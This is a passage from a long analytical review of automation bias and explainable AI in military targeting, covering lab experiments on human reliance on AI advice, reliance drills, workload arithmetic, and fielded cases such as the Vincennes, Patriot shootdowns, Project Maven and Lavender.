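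Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent summary makes advice easier to accept and its uncertainty less noticeable. An armed force that adds a chat window to a targeting display should take this possibility seriously. People rated the conversation's explanations more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90), so user feedback would probably not reveal the problem.

### How this compares with research in other fields

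An armed force can draw only limited conclusions from these experiments because of who took part. Gardony and colleagues tested serving soldiers, and Setter and colleagues tested expert radar analysts. But Dzindolet and colleagues used students, Knocton and colleagues recruited at a university, and Wright and colleagues recruited students and local residents. Nguyen and colleagues required experience with AI but not with drones. Experts might ignore a bad explanation that would persuade a student, but the radar analysts' false alarms and the soldiers' loss of caution show that experts and soldiers can be misled too.

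*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled earlier experiments. People who received AI advice with explanations performed better than people who worked alone, but not better than people who received the advice without explanations.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

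This pattern may arise because someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. An analyst who can barely read radar images has little basis for overruling a classifier that classifies them accurately. She will sometimes overrule it anyway, often wrongly. An explanation helps only if it gives her a new basis for deciding when to overrule it.

Turek's summary of the DARPA programme is more favourable, reporting that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. But it gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to weigh against experiments such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues, in which explanations did most harm when the AI was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also reports that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

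Even when the average effect of explanations is near zero, some may help and others may harm, depending on what people can do with them.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of an AI. The AI proposed an answer, and the explanation could show a path through the maze. In hard mazes, where checking whether a marked path crosses a wall is much easier than finding a path, the explanation reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. People had less reason to use the explanation when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

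Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations in published experiments don't allow this. For example, a marked path through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, but a heat map on a radar image doesn't prove whether the object is a launcher.

A small calculation shows how this works for the analyst. Checking a label is worthwhile if

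$$p\,q\,V>c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the label is wrong, $q$ is the chance that the check would reveal the error, $V$ is how much time the force would spend to avoid one such error, and $c$ is the time the check takes.

Suppose an operator is screening labels at an early stage, 10 percent of them are wrong, and the force would spend 30 minutes to avoid passing one wrong label to the next stage. Interpreting the radar image from scratch takes five minutes and reveals 90 percent of errors. That check is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 30 = 2.7 minutes, less than the time it takes, so she would reasonably accept the label without it. Now suppose the display adds reference images of a launcher and a harvester from the same viewing angle. Comparing them with the radar image takes one minute and reveals 60 percent of errors. This check is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 30 = 1.8 minutes, more than the time it takes,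 so she should do it, and she will catch errors she would otherwise have let through.

A persuasive explanation changes a different part of the formula, the operator's estimate of the error rate. Suppose the display instead adds a neat heat map that lowers her estimate from 10 to 3 percent, although the real rate has not changed. Even if the reference images are one click away, comparing them now seems worth only 0.03 × 0.6 × 30 = 0.54 minutes, so she stops checking.

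This account fits most of the experiments above, although few of them measured how much effort checking took. The students at Cameron University learned why the aid might err, but this did not help them find the soldier in a particular slide. The reasons in the convoy experiment were more useful because participants could compare them with the commander's messages. The SHAP values for the drone alerts showed what the classifier had used, but someone would still have had to go through the data to find out whether an attack had happened.

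It also suggests which explanations are worth building for targeting. In the submarine scenario, the heat map pointed the officer to a part of a photograph where she could recognise a harpoon, so checking took seconds. On a radar image, the same kind of heat map might only point her to three bright dots. A second sensor, the runner-up class or a reference image from the right angle would probably be easier to check. For a language model's claim about a manual, a page number is enough.

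An explanation cannot make checking quick when the decisive evidence is missing. If the launcher and the harvester look the same from a certain angle, the analyst needs another radar pass. Quick checks also matter less at the final stage. If the force would spend 300 minutes to avoid a wrong approval, interpreting the image from scratch is worth 27 minutes in the earlier example and takes only five. Someone should therefore do it however good the explanation looks.

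## How do training, time pressure and workload change reliance?

A one-minute check helps only if the analyst has time for it and knows what to look for. Two analysts with the same display may therefore rely on it very differently if one has more practice identifying vehicles or a shorter queue.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit.

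In most of the timed rounds, participants received advice after answering and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The advice was correct or incorrect at random and came without an explanation.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Skill at the task made some difference. With AI advice, people who had got all five practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got all five right.

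People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with some background know enough to be confident about AI but not enough to see its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make staff rely on AI more. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different backgrounds may have differed in other ways too. The study also had few people at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

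Participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had a shorter time limit (7 seconds instead of 10), hid more of the aircraft, and always came last. Any of these differences could explain the increase, so it is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the nine-country study who had attended university.

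| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer after advice (descriptive tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

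The paper gives two sets of switching rates without explaining why, but in both, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than the public did. The descriptive tables seem to cover every round with advice. The rates in the main text are about half as high, so they probably leave out some switches, perhaps those towards correct advice.

The error rates also need careful interpretation. Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as switching to wrong AI advice, and algorithm aversion as rejecting correct AI advice. But their totals of 516 and 1,592 are almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, whether correct or wrong. If half of that advice was wrong, cadets switched to wrong advice about 8 percent of the time they received it, and the public about 18 percent. These figures agree with the paper's estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent, which adjust for differences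 between the groups.

The figures for algorithm aversion are probably much too high. Cadets would have received correct AI advice in about 258 of the easier rounds, and they kept their answer in 229 of them. Since the cadets were good at the task, most had probably already answered correctly and had nothing to change. These numbers therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

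### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Several other explanations are possible.

The most obvious difference between the groups is that the cadets could do the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers gives 50 percent, so many of them had learned little about telling the aircraft apart. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The groups still differ in reliance after the paper adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

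Knowledge of AI is a less convincing reason. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the same analysis neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets also switched about as rarely for a human analyst (6.1 percent) as for an AI (6.5 percent), which looks more like confidence in their own answers than knowledge of algorithms.

The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its shape doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. It doesn't, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice could have changed in three years. The cadets were also all from one American institution, while the public came from nine countries.

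The cadets' reliance may not have been more appropriate in general. The advice was right only about half the time, so people who could identify the aircraft did best by ignoring it. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time, the same reluctance to follow advice could make an officer reject many real launchers.

The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence. It is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Armed forces should therefore be careful about what they tell officers about a system's testing, because officers may act on it.

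A better test of training would randomly assign some cadets to a course, then compare the groups as they work with an adviser whose accuracy matches its description. It could also compare a course about AI with extra practice at identifying aircraft. The evidence so far slightly favours practice.

### What time pressure does

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave 28 pathology experts a version of their real job. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit.

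The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm time pressure did to their unassisted estimates. But in about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct to the wrong side of a clinical threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since people don't always give the same estimate twice. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved closer to the AI's number. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

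In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 online workers choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent. It always gave a reason that workers could check against the rules. Some workers saw the recommendation from the start, and others had to answer first. Half of the workers had a 60-second countdown for each alien, although they could go over it.

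| | Time per case | Score | Followed a flawed recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no countdown | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice first, countdown | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no countdown | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, countdown | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |
| No AI, no countdown | 86 s | 0.66 | n/a |
| No AI, countdown | 44 s | 0.51 | n/a |

When people choosing a medicine saw the advice from the start, a countdown raised the share of flawed recommendations they followed from 41 to 59 percent, even though the reasons given were easy to check. Those reasons could be true of an inferior medicine, so a hurried person could confirm one and stop looking for a better option. Similarly, an analyst might confirm that a vehicle has four axles without considering which other vehicles do too.

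The AI still helped under pressure. The average score was 0.66 with it and 0.51 without it, so taking the software away from a hurried analyst could easily make her decisions worse.

Time pressure also had a lasting effect. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the countdown on and off every five minutes, and people who had worked with it stayed fast after it disappeared. An analyst may therefore keep habits from a busy night when work is quiet. A trial that tests only rested staff in a quiet room would not show this effect.

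Other experiments have found conflicting effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and others in which they relied on it less. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure lowered both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which means that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. The paper's explanation is that stressed people relied more on the AI, but that alone would have raised relative AI reliance, because they would have accepted more of the correct advice too.

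The same experiment put money at risk for some participants. They took 40 percent longer over their first answers, but their accuracy and reliance got worse. This suggests that high stakes alone may not make operators careful, though a small payment for an online task is a poor substitute for responsibility for an attack.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Swaroop and colleagues' results suggest that commit-first interfaces, which require people to answer before seeing the advice, can protect them from some of the effects of time pressure. Under a countdown, people who answered first followed 44 percent of flawed recommendations, compared with 59 percent for those who saw the advice immediately. Without the countdown, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

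When analysts run out of time, the easiest thing to do is accept the software's label if it is already on the screen, or keep their own answer, such as "harvester", if a commit-first interface had them enter it first. This would fit an experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues describe, in which giving people less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. A commit-first interface can therefore also make people miss good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite a concern that experts who have worked out their own answer may pay less attention to the AI's.

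In the alien experiment, answering first took 14 seconds longer per case under time pressure, or about 23 minutes over 100 cases. About 40 of those 100 recommendations would be flawed, and people would follow about six fewer of them, so each one avoided would take roughly four extra minutes. If only 5 percent of recommendations were flawed and nothing else changed, each one avoided would take about 31 extra minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the item next. The added time would be small for a final approval but large for an early stage that another analyst will check anyway.

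Some people also benefit more than others from answering before they see the advice. On hard cases under time pressure, the half of the participants who tended to follow flawed advice scored 70 percent when they answered first and 55 percent when they saw the advice first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. People's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable over 20 minutes, so software could identify those who need to answer first. But this was an exploratory analysis, and nobody knows how stable the tendency is over months of shifts.

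In target recognition, if software chooses which images the analyst sees, she knows before she answers that it has found something, even if the label is hidden. The force could mix in images without detections, but she would have to spend time on those too.

### How long each item gets

Workload sets a limit on all of these checks. As an illustration, suppose software produces 5,000 items a day that a person must review. This is an invented number, not a report of any system's output. If the force keeps $s$ seats staffed around the clock, the average time for each of $n$ items is

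$$t=\frac{1440\,s}{n}\ \text{minutes}$$

because a day has 1,440 minutes. Fifty seats give each item 14.4 minutes, and ten seats give it 2.9.

| Average minutes per item | 50 seats | 10 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Items arrive evenly, and analysts do nothing else | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Other duties take half of the analysts' time | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Half of the items arrive within four hours (during those hours) | 4.8 | 1.0 |

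Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Fifty seats therefore require 210 analysts and ten require 42, before allowing for leave. If policy requires two people to review each item independently, the time available for each review halves again.

In the earlier example, interpreting a radar image from scratch took five minutes and comparing it with reference images took one. Interpreting every item from scratch would take at least 17.4 seats. Ten seats would be enough to compare every item with reference images and also interpret about 38 percent from scratch, but somebody has to choose which ones. If the software chooses the items with low confidence scores, those it got wrong with high confidence scores get only the one-minute comparison.

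The force could instead raise the score an object needs to reach the queue. Analysts would have more time for each remaining item, but more real launchers would never reach them. An officer's statement that "a human reviews every target" is therefore not very informative without the number of items and reviewers.

More time per item doesn't guarantee more attention. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have mainly linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once, but have also found it in people with a single task, possibly because the output was hard to verify. Someone with 14 minutes but no other evidence may be no better able to judge the output than someone with three minutes.

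### Reliance drills

An armed force can test whether its staff still notice an AI system's errors by planting some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this routinely and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own employees.

The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the danger of planting it. It then runs the drill, checks for harm, and helps the people who missed the mistake, first with a simple warning and then with training if necessary. If many people miss the mistake, the problem is probably in the procedures, and the organisation may need to change those instead.

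Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. If an analyst in a drill accepts a planted false launcher label on an image she could not have interpreted anyway, her mistake shows a lack of skill or evidence rather than over-reliance. To test for over-reliance, a force could plant false labels on images that similar analysts have identified correctly without the software.

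A drill that contains only wrong labels would also reward analysts for rejecting everything. The organisers need to include correct labels as well and count how often analysts reject them, particularly since Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make staff too suspicious of the AI.

The drills may also make employees anxious that their employer could trick them at any moment, and some may turn to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills. The greatest danger is that a planted error causes real harm. Office software can block an email before it leaves, but in a targeting system, a false launcher that escaped the drill could end up on a target list, or remain in a database where another analyst later treats it as real.

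For this reason, Hunter and colleagues say military drills must take place in a dedicated training environment. They suggest long sessions, to imitate the sustained attention the job demands, and errors that range from mild to potentially lethal. But people in a training room know they are being tested, so they may catch errors there that they would miss on duty.

Realistic drills are also slow to produce useful results. In an example about doctors' emails, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in one out of a thousand messages. At that rate, an analyst who reviews 100 items a shift would see one planted error every ten shifts, so it would take 200 shifts to see how she handled 20 of them. A unit reviewing 5,000 items a day at the same rate would see about 150 in a month, which is enough to estimate its overall detection rate to within about eight percentage points, but not to judge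 individuals. Training sessions can use many more errors, but this makes people expect them.

Reliance drills, which expose users to planted errors, are still a proposal. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students in three groups. One group would work alone, another would have AI assistance, and the third would have AI assistance with one or two planted errors, followed by feedback. They report no results, so it is unknown whether drills reduce over-reliance or how long any effect would last.

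### Where to spend the time

None of these experiments directly compared training, extra time or commit-first interfaces with explanations, but all four take time from the same staff. At 5,000 items a day, an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read uses about 1.7 seats. Answering first would add 14 seconds per item, or 0.8 seats, but the 14 seconds comes from puzzles that people could solve in about a minute. If an analyst needs five minutes to reach her own answer from a radar image, a full commit-first procedure needs 17.4 seats. The procedure is much more worthwhile for photographs, where she can name the vehicle in a few seconds.

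Extra time is probably the most useful of these measures when staff are badly overloaded. Removing the countdown reduced how often people followed flawed recommendations by 18 percentage points, and they had an explanation both with and without the countdown.

An analyst who has practiced the task can use her own skill when the software gives an image a wrong label and a persuasive explanation. That skill takes much longer to build than a display, though, and the evidence that it reduces over-reliance comes from comparing people who already differed in skill or experience.

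A force could help settle the choice by running drills with and without the explanation display, using both correct and wrong labels. If analysts are no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones with the explanations, the 1.7 seats would be better used to give every item more time.

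## What does the record of fielded systems show?

Evidence about real operations comes from accident inquiries, journalists and monitoring groups. These sources mostly cover disasters, so they can show how reliance on software goes wrong but not how often. They also seldom reveal what was on the operators' screens. In drills and experiments, by contrast, researchers can plant wrong labels and count how many operators accept them.

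### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and read their transponder codes. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the system's recordings. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one had read a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

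Aegis had the right information, but the crew could not see it easily. The large screens in the command centre showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, someone had to read the altitude from a small display, wait, and compare it with the next reading, during a gun battle. The word "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol would have helped more than an account of how Aegis tracked it.

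The crew of the Vincennes seem to have believed that they were acting on Aegis's data, so it is doubtful that they distrusted the system, although people often cite the case as one of a crew rejecting a machine that was right. Fogarty's inquiry blamed stress and the tendency to fit new information to an expected attack. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a different aircraft, and later analysts suggested that someone typed in the old number and read the wrong altitude. Nobody has established whether anyone did.

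### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air-defence system relied on it when it was wrong. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the criteria for this class were broad enough to cover such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, the battery lacked its full communications equipment, and the crew had about a minute to decide.

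An explanation of the classification might have made things worse. "Descending fast towards the radar" would have accurately explained why the software classified the object as a missile, but it also describes an aircraft coming in to land. The crew needed a warning that the criteria were broad and that a missing transponder reply could mean a broken transponder.

The F/A-18 case is a less clear example of a person accepting a recommendation. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the software reported a ballistic missile and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it launched without a further decision to fire.

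In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had been trained to trust the software. It also judged that Patriot had performed well against ballistic missiles. The system engaged nine of them, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alerts in addition to nine correct ones, so almost a third of its missile alerts would be wrong.

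Ordering crews to trust the software more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot crews more dangerous, and an order to trust it less could have let a real missile through. Neither crew could quickly tell whether the information in front of them was right.

### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to military targeting and logistics. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it day to day. Manson told Hendrix that poor record-keeping about roadside bombs had infuriated Cukor in earlier wars, and that he wanted to deliver AI straight to the people running operations instead of routing everything through the intelligence branch. Direct delivery can save hours, but it may also remove analysts who would have questioned a label.

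Google was Maven's first technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the software company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two main components. The first is a set of computer-vision models that several contractors trained to detect objects in drone video and other imagery. The second is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines those detections with radar, satellite and text data in a single display.

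Manson's book puts the early detectors' accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain and sometimes below 10 percent, according to *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Intercept. This fits the radar experiments in which networks failed on unfamiliar scenes. However, "accuracy" could mean the share of objects a detector found or the share of its detections that were correct.

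An early success for the detector led to a disputed strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Barakat, a farm worker in the vehicle, lost an arm and his two friends died. He said they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

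The software correctly detected a vehicle. A heat map would presumably have marked the vehicle accurately too, but it would not have shown who was inside. It is not publicly known what Maven displayed to the commander or what other evidence he had.

### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

The Maven Smart System now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

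These figures are hard to interpret because "process" could mean anything from updating a record to recommending an attack, but they are certainly not counts of strikes. In the interview with Hendrix, published on 9 April 2026, Manson said US forces had hit about 12,000 targets in Iran since the war began on 28 February. That averages roughly 300 a day, although they hit 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Most of the system's daily capacity must therefore go to targets that nobody attacks that day, or to repeated work on the same targets.

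No public figure gives the number of people who review these targets, the time they spend on each or the share they reject.

Manson's best evidence about what operators see concerns an army artillery targeter. He was sceptical at first but came to use the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, though he could see little of why the software had flagged them. This resembles the automation bias measured in experiments, but Manson does not report how often the suggestions were right or whether anyone else checked them later, so readers cannot tell whether he was wrong to accept them.

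The US military nevertheless uses Maven widely. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the Pentagon made it a formal "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding. The commentary also claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, but "supported" is vague and would include strikes for which the software only drew a target on a map.

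### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also arrived in December 2017 at an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes for the two years before and after, and Bot Mutiny gives the totals. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those totals.

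| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, because at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

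Maven may still have contributed to the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But the US government was making other changes too. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which lifted stricter rules from the Obama years. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules covered about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period.

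The main obstacle is that the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified. Suppose that 50 of the 153 strikes used it. If 5 of the 31 harmful strikes were among those 50, then 10 percent of the Maven strikes and 25 percent of the others harmed civilians. If 20 of the 31 were among them, the rates would be 40 and 11 percent. The published totals are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether strikes that used Maven harmed civilians more or less often than the others.

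Even a full list of strikes would not allow a fair comparison, because commanders may have used Maven in the hardest cases. A fair comparison would need strikes carried out under the same rules and in similar places, with a record of what the software contributed to each.

The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* points out that several forces carry out strikes in Somalia, so broad criteria for counting American strikes risk including other countries' attacks. Narrow criteria would miss covert American strikes.

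People can also make these mistakes without a classifier. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes a US attack on a pickup truck in April 2018. A task force had watched live video and noted every "adult male" who got in or out. It mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for a man, and the strike killed both. The Pentagon's investigation found that staff had followed standard procedures. The attack came within two years after Maven's arrival, but the timing alone is not evidence that Maven played a part.

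Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no public evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate, is well supported. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The classified records might support or refute that claim.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most specific claims about review times come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's reports on Israel's war in Gaza for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (2023) describes the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. *Lavender* (2024) describes a system that rates people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The system relies mostly on communications and surveillance data, such as whether a person is in a chat group with a known militant or changes phones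 often.

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found about 90 percent correct, and then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone.

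At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking for a man's voice would catch the error when the phone belonged to a woman, but not when it belonged to a policeman or aid worker whose calls resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the conditions of international law and the military's own directives. It has also described the Gospel as a tool whose recommendations a human analyst checks.

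The two sides may disagree partly because one describes written procedure and the other describes practice. An army can require an independent examination while tired officers spend 20 seconds on it. The two sides also contradict each other on what Lavender is, and outsiders cannot settle that question because they have neither the software nor its logs. The officers' accounts are detailed and agree on many points, which makes them hard to dismiss, but they do not establish how many reviews took 20 seconds or how many attacks followed from a wrong rating.

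Showing reasons on the screen might have helped in this case, if officers had had time to read them. An analyst can investigate a reason like "shares a chat group with a known militant" in a way that they can't investigate a bright patch on a radar image. The evidence is also weak enough that seeing it might have made some officers hesitate.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the war with Iran, an American missile struck a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 170 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, a report by the Iranian state outlet Mehr News Agency.

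The US military opened an investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 22 November, there was still no official statement of the cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that drew on The Atlantic.

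No published official finding therefore establishes whether AI contributed. The Pentagon has not confirmed unofficial accounts of the cause. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has acknowledged using AI tools in the war, and Manson reports that they were the Maven Smart System with computer vision and Claude. This makes it plausible that the software handled the target at some stage, but does not show that it proposed the school, labelled it wrongly or influenced whoever approved the strike.

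Even some of the people who oversee the military seem to lack this information. Mehr quotes a US senator who saw no reason to believe that AI was involved in targeting in Iran, but wanted to know "for a fact". She feared that a school could be bombed because the AI could not tell the difference, nobody was watching the site, or the data were ten years old.

Each of these failures would need a different remedy. If a classifier mistook a school for a military building, an explanation might have exposed the error. If the data were old, even a faithful explanation would have described the building as it used to be, and a date on the image would have been more useful. If nobody looked at a recent picture, the remedy would be to require someone to check one. Investigators need logs that trace the decision to find out which of these failures occurred, if any.

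### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, because targeting could become too fast for people to verify the software's output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The US military says that commanders always make the final decision, according to GZERO Media. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum time for reviewing a target or a minimum amount of evidence that the reviewer must see.

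The witnesses and the military could both be right, because a commander may make every final decision and still have no practical way to check most of them. Manson reports that Central Command has said AI has cut some work from hours or days to seconds. The speedup is harmless if the work was copying coordinates between databases, but much riskier if it included comparing a target with recent imagery.

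The Pentagon could answer part of the criticism by publishing how many proposed targets its officers reject and an error rate from later checks. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were wrong and officers rejected ten, at least 90 wrong proposals would have passed human review.

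## Do explanations make anyone accountable?

Suppose the officer approves an attack on the vehicle by the barn, and it turns out to be a combine harvester with a farmer inside. People are accountable for the mistake if they have to justify their part in it and can face consequences when the justification is poor. The officer might use an explanation on the screen to decide lawfully, and investigators might later use it to judge her. How much the explanation matters depends first on what the law required her to know.

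### What the law requires before an attack

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply to her decision. Their main written source is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it, but much of this law also binds countries outside the treaty as customary international law.

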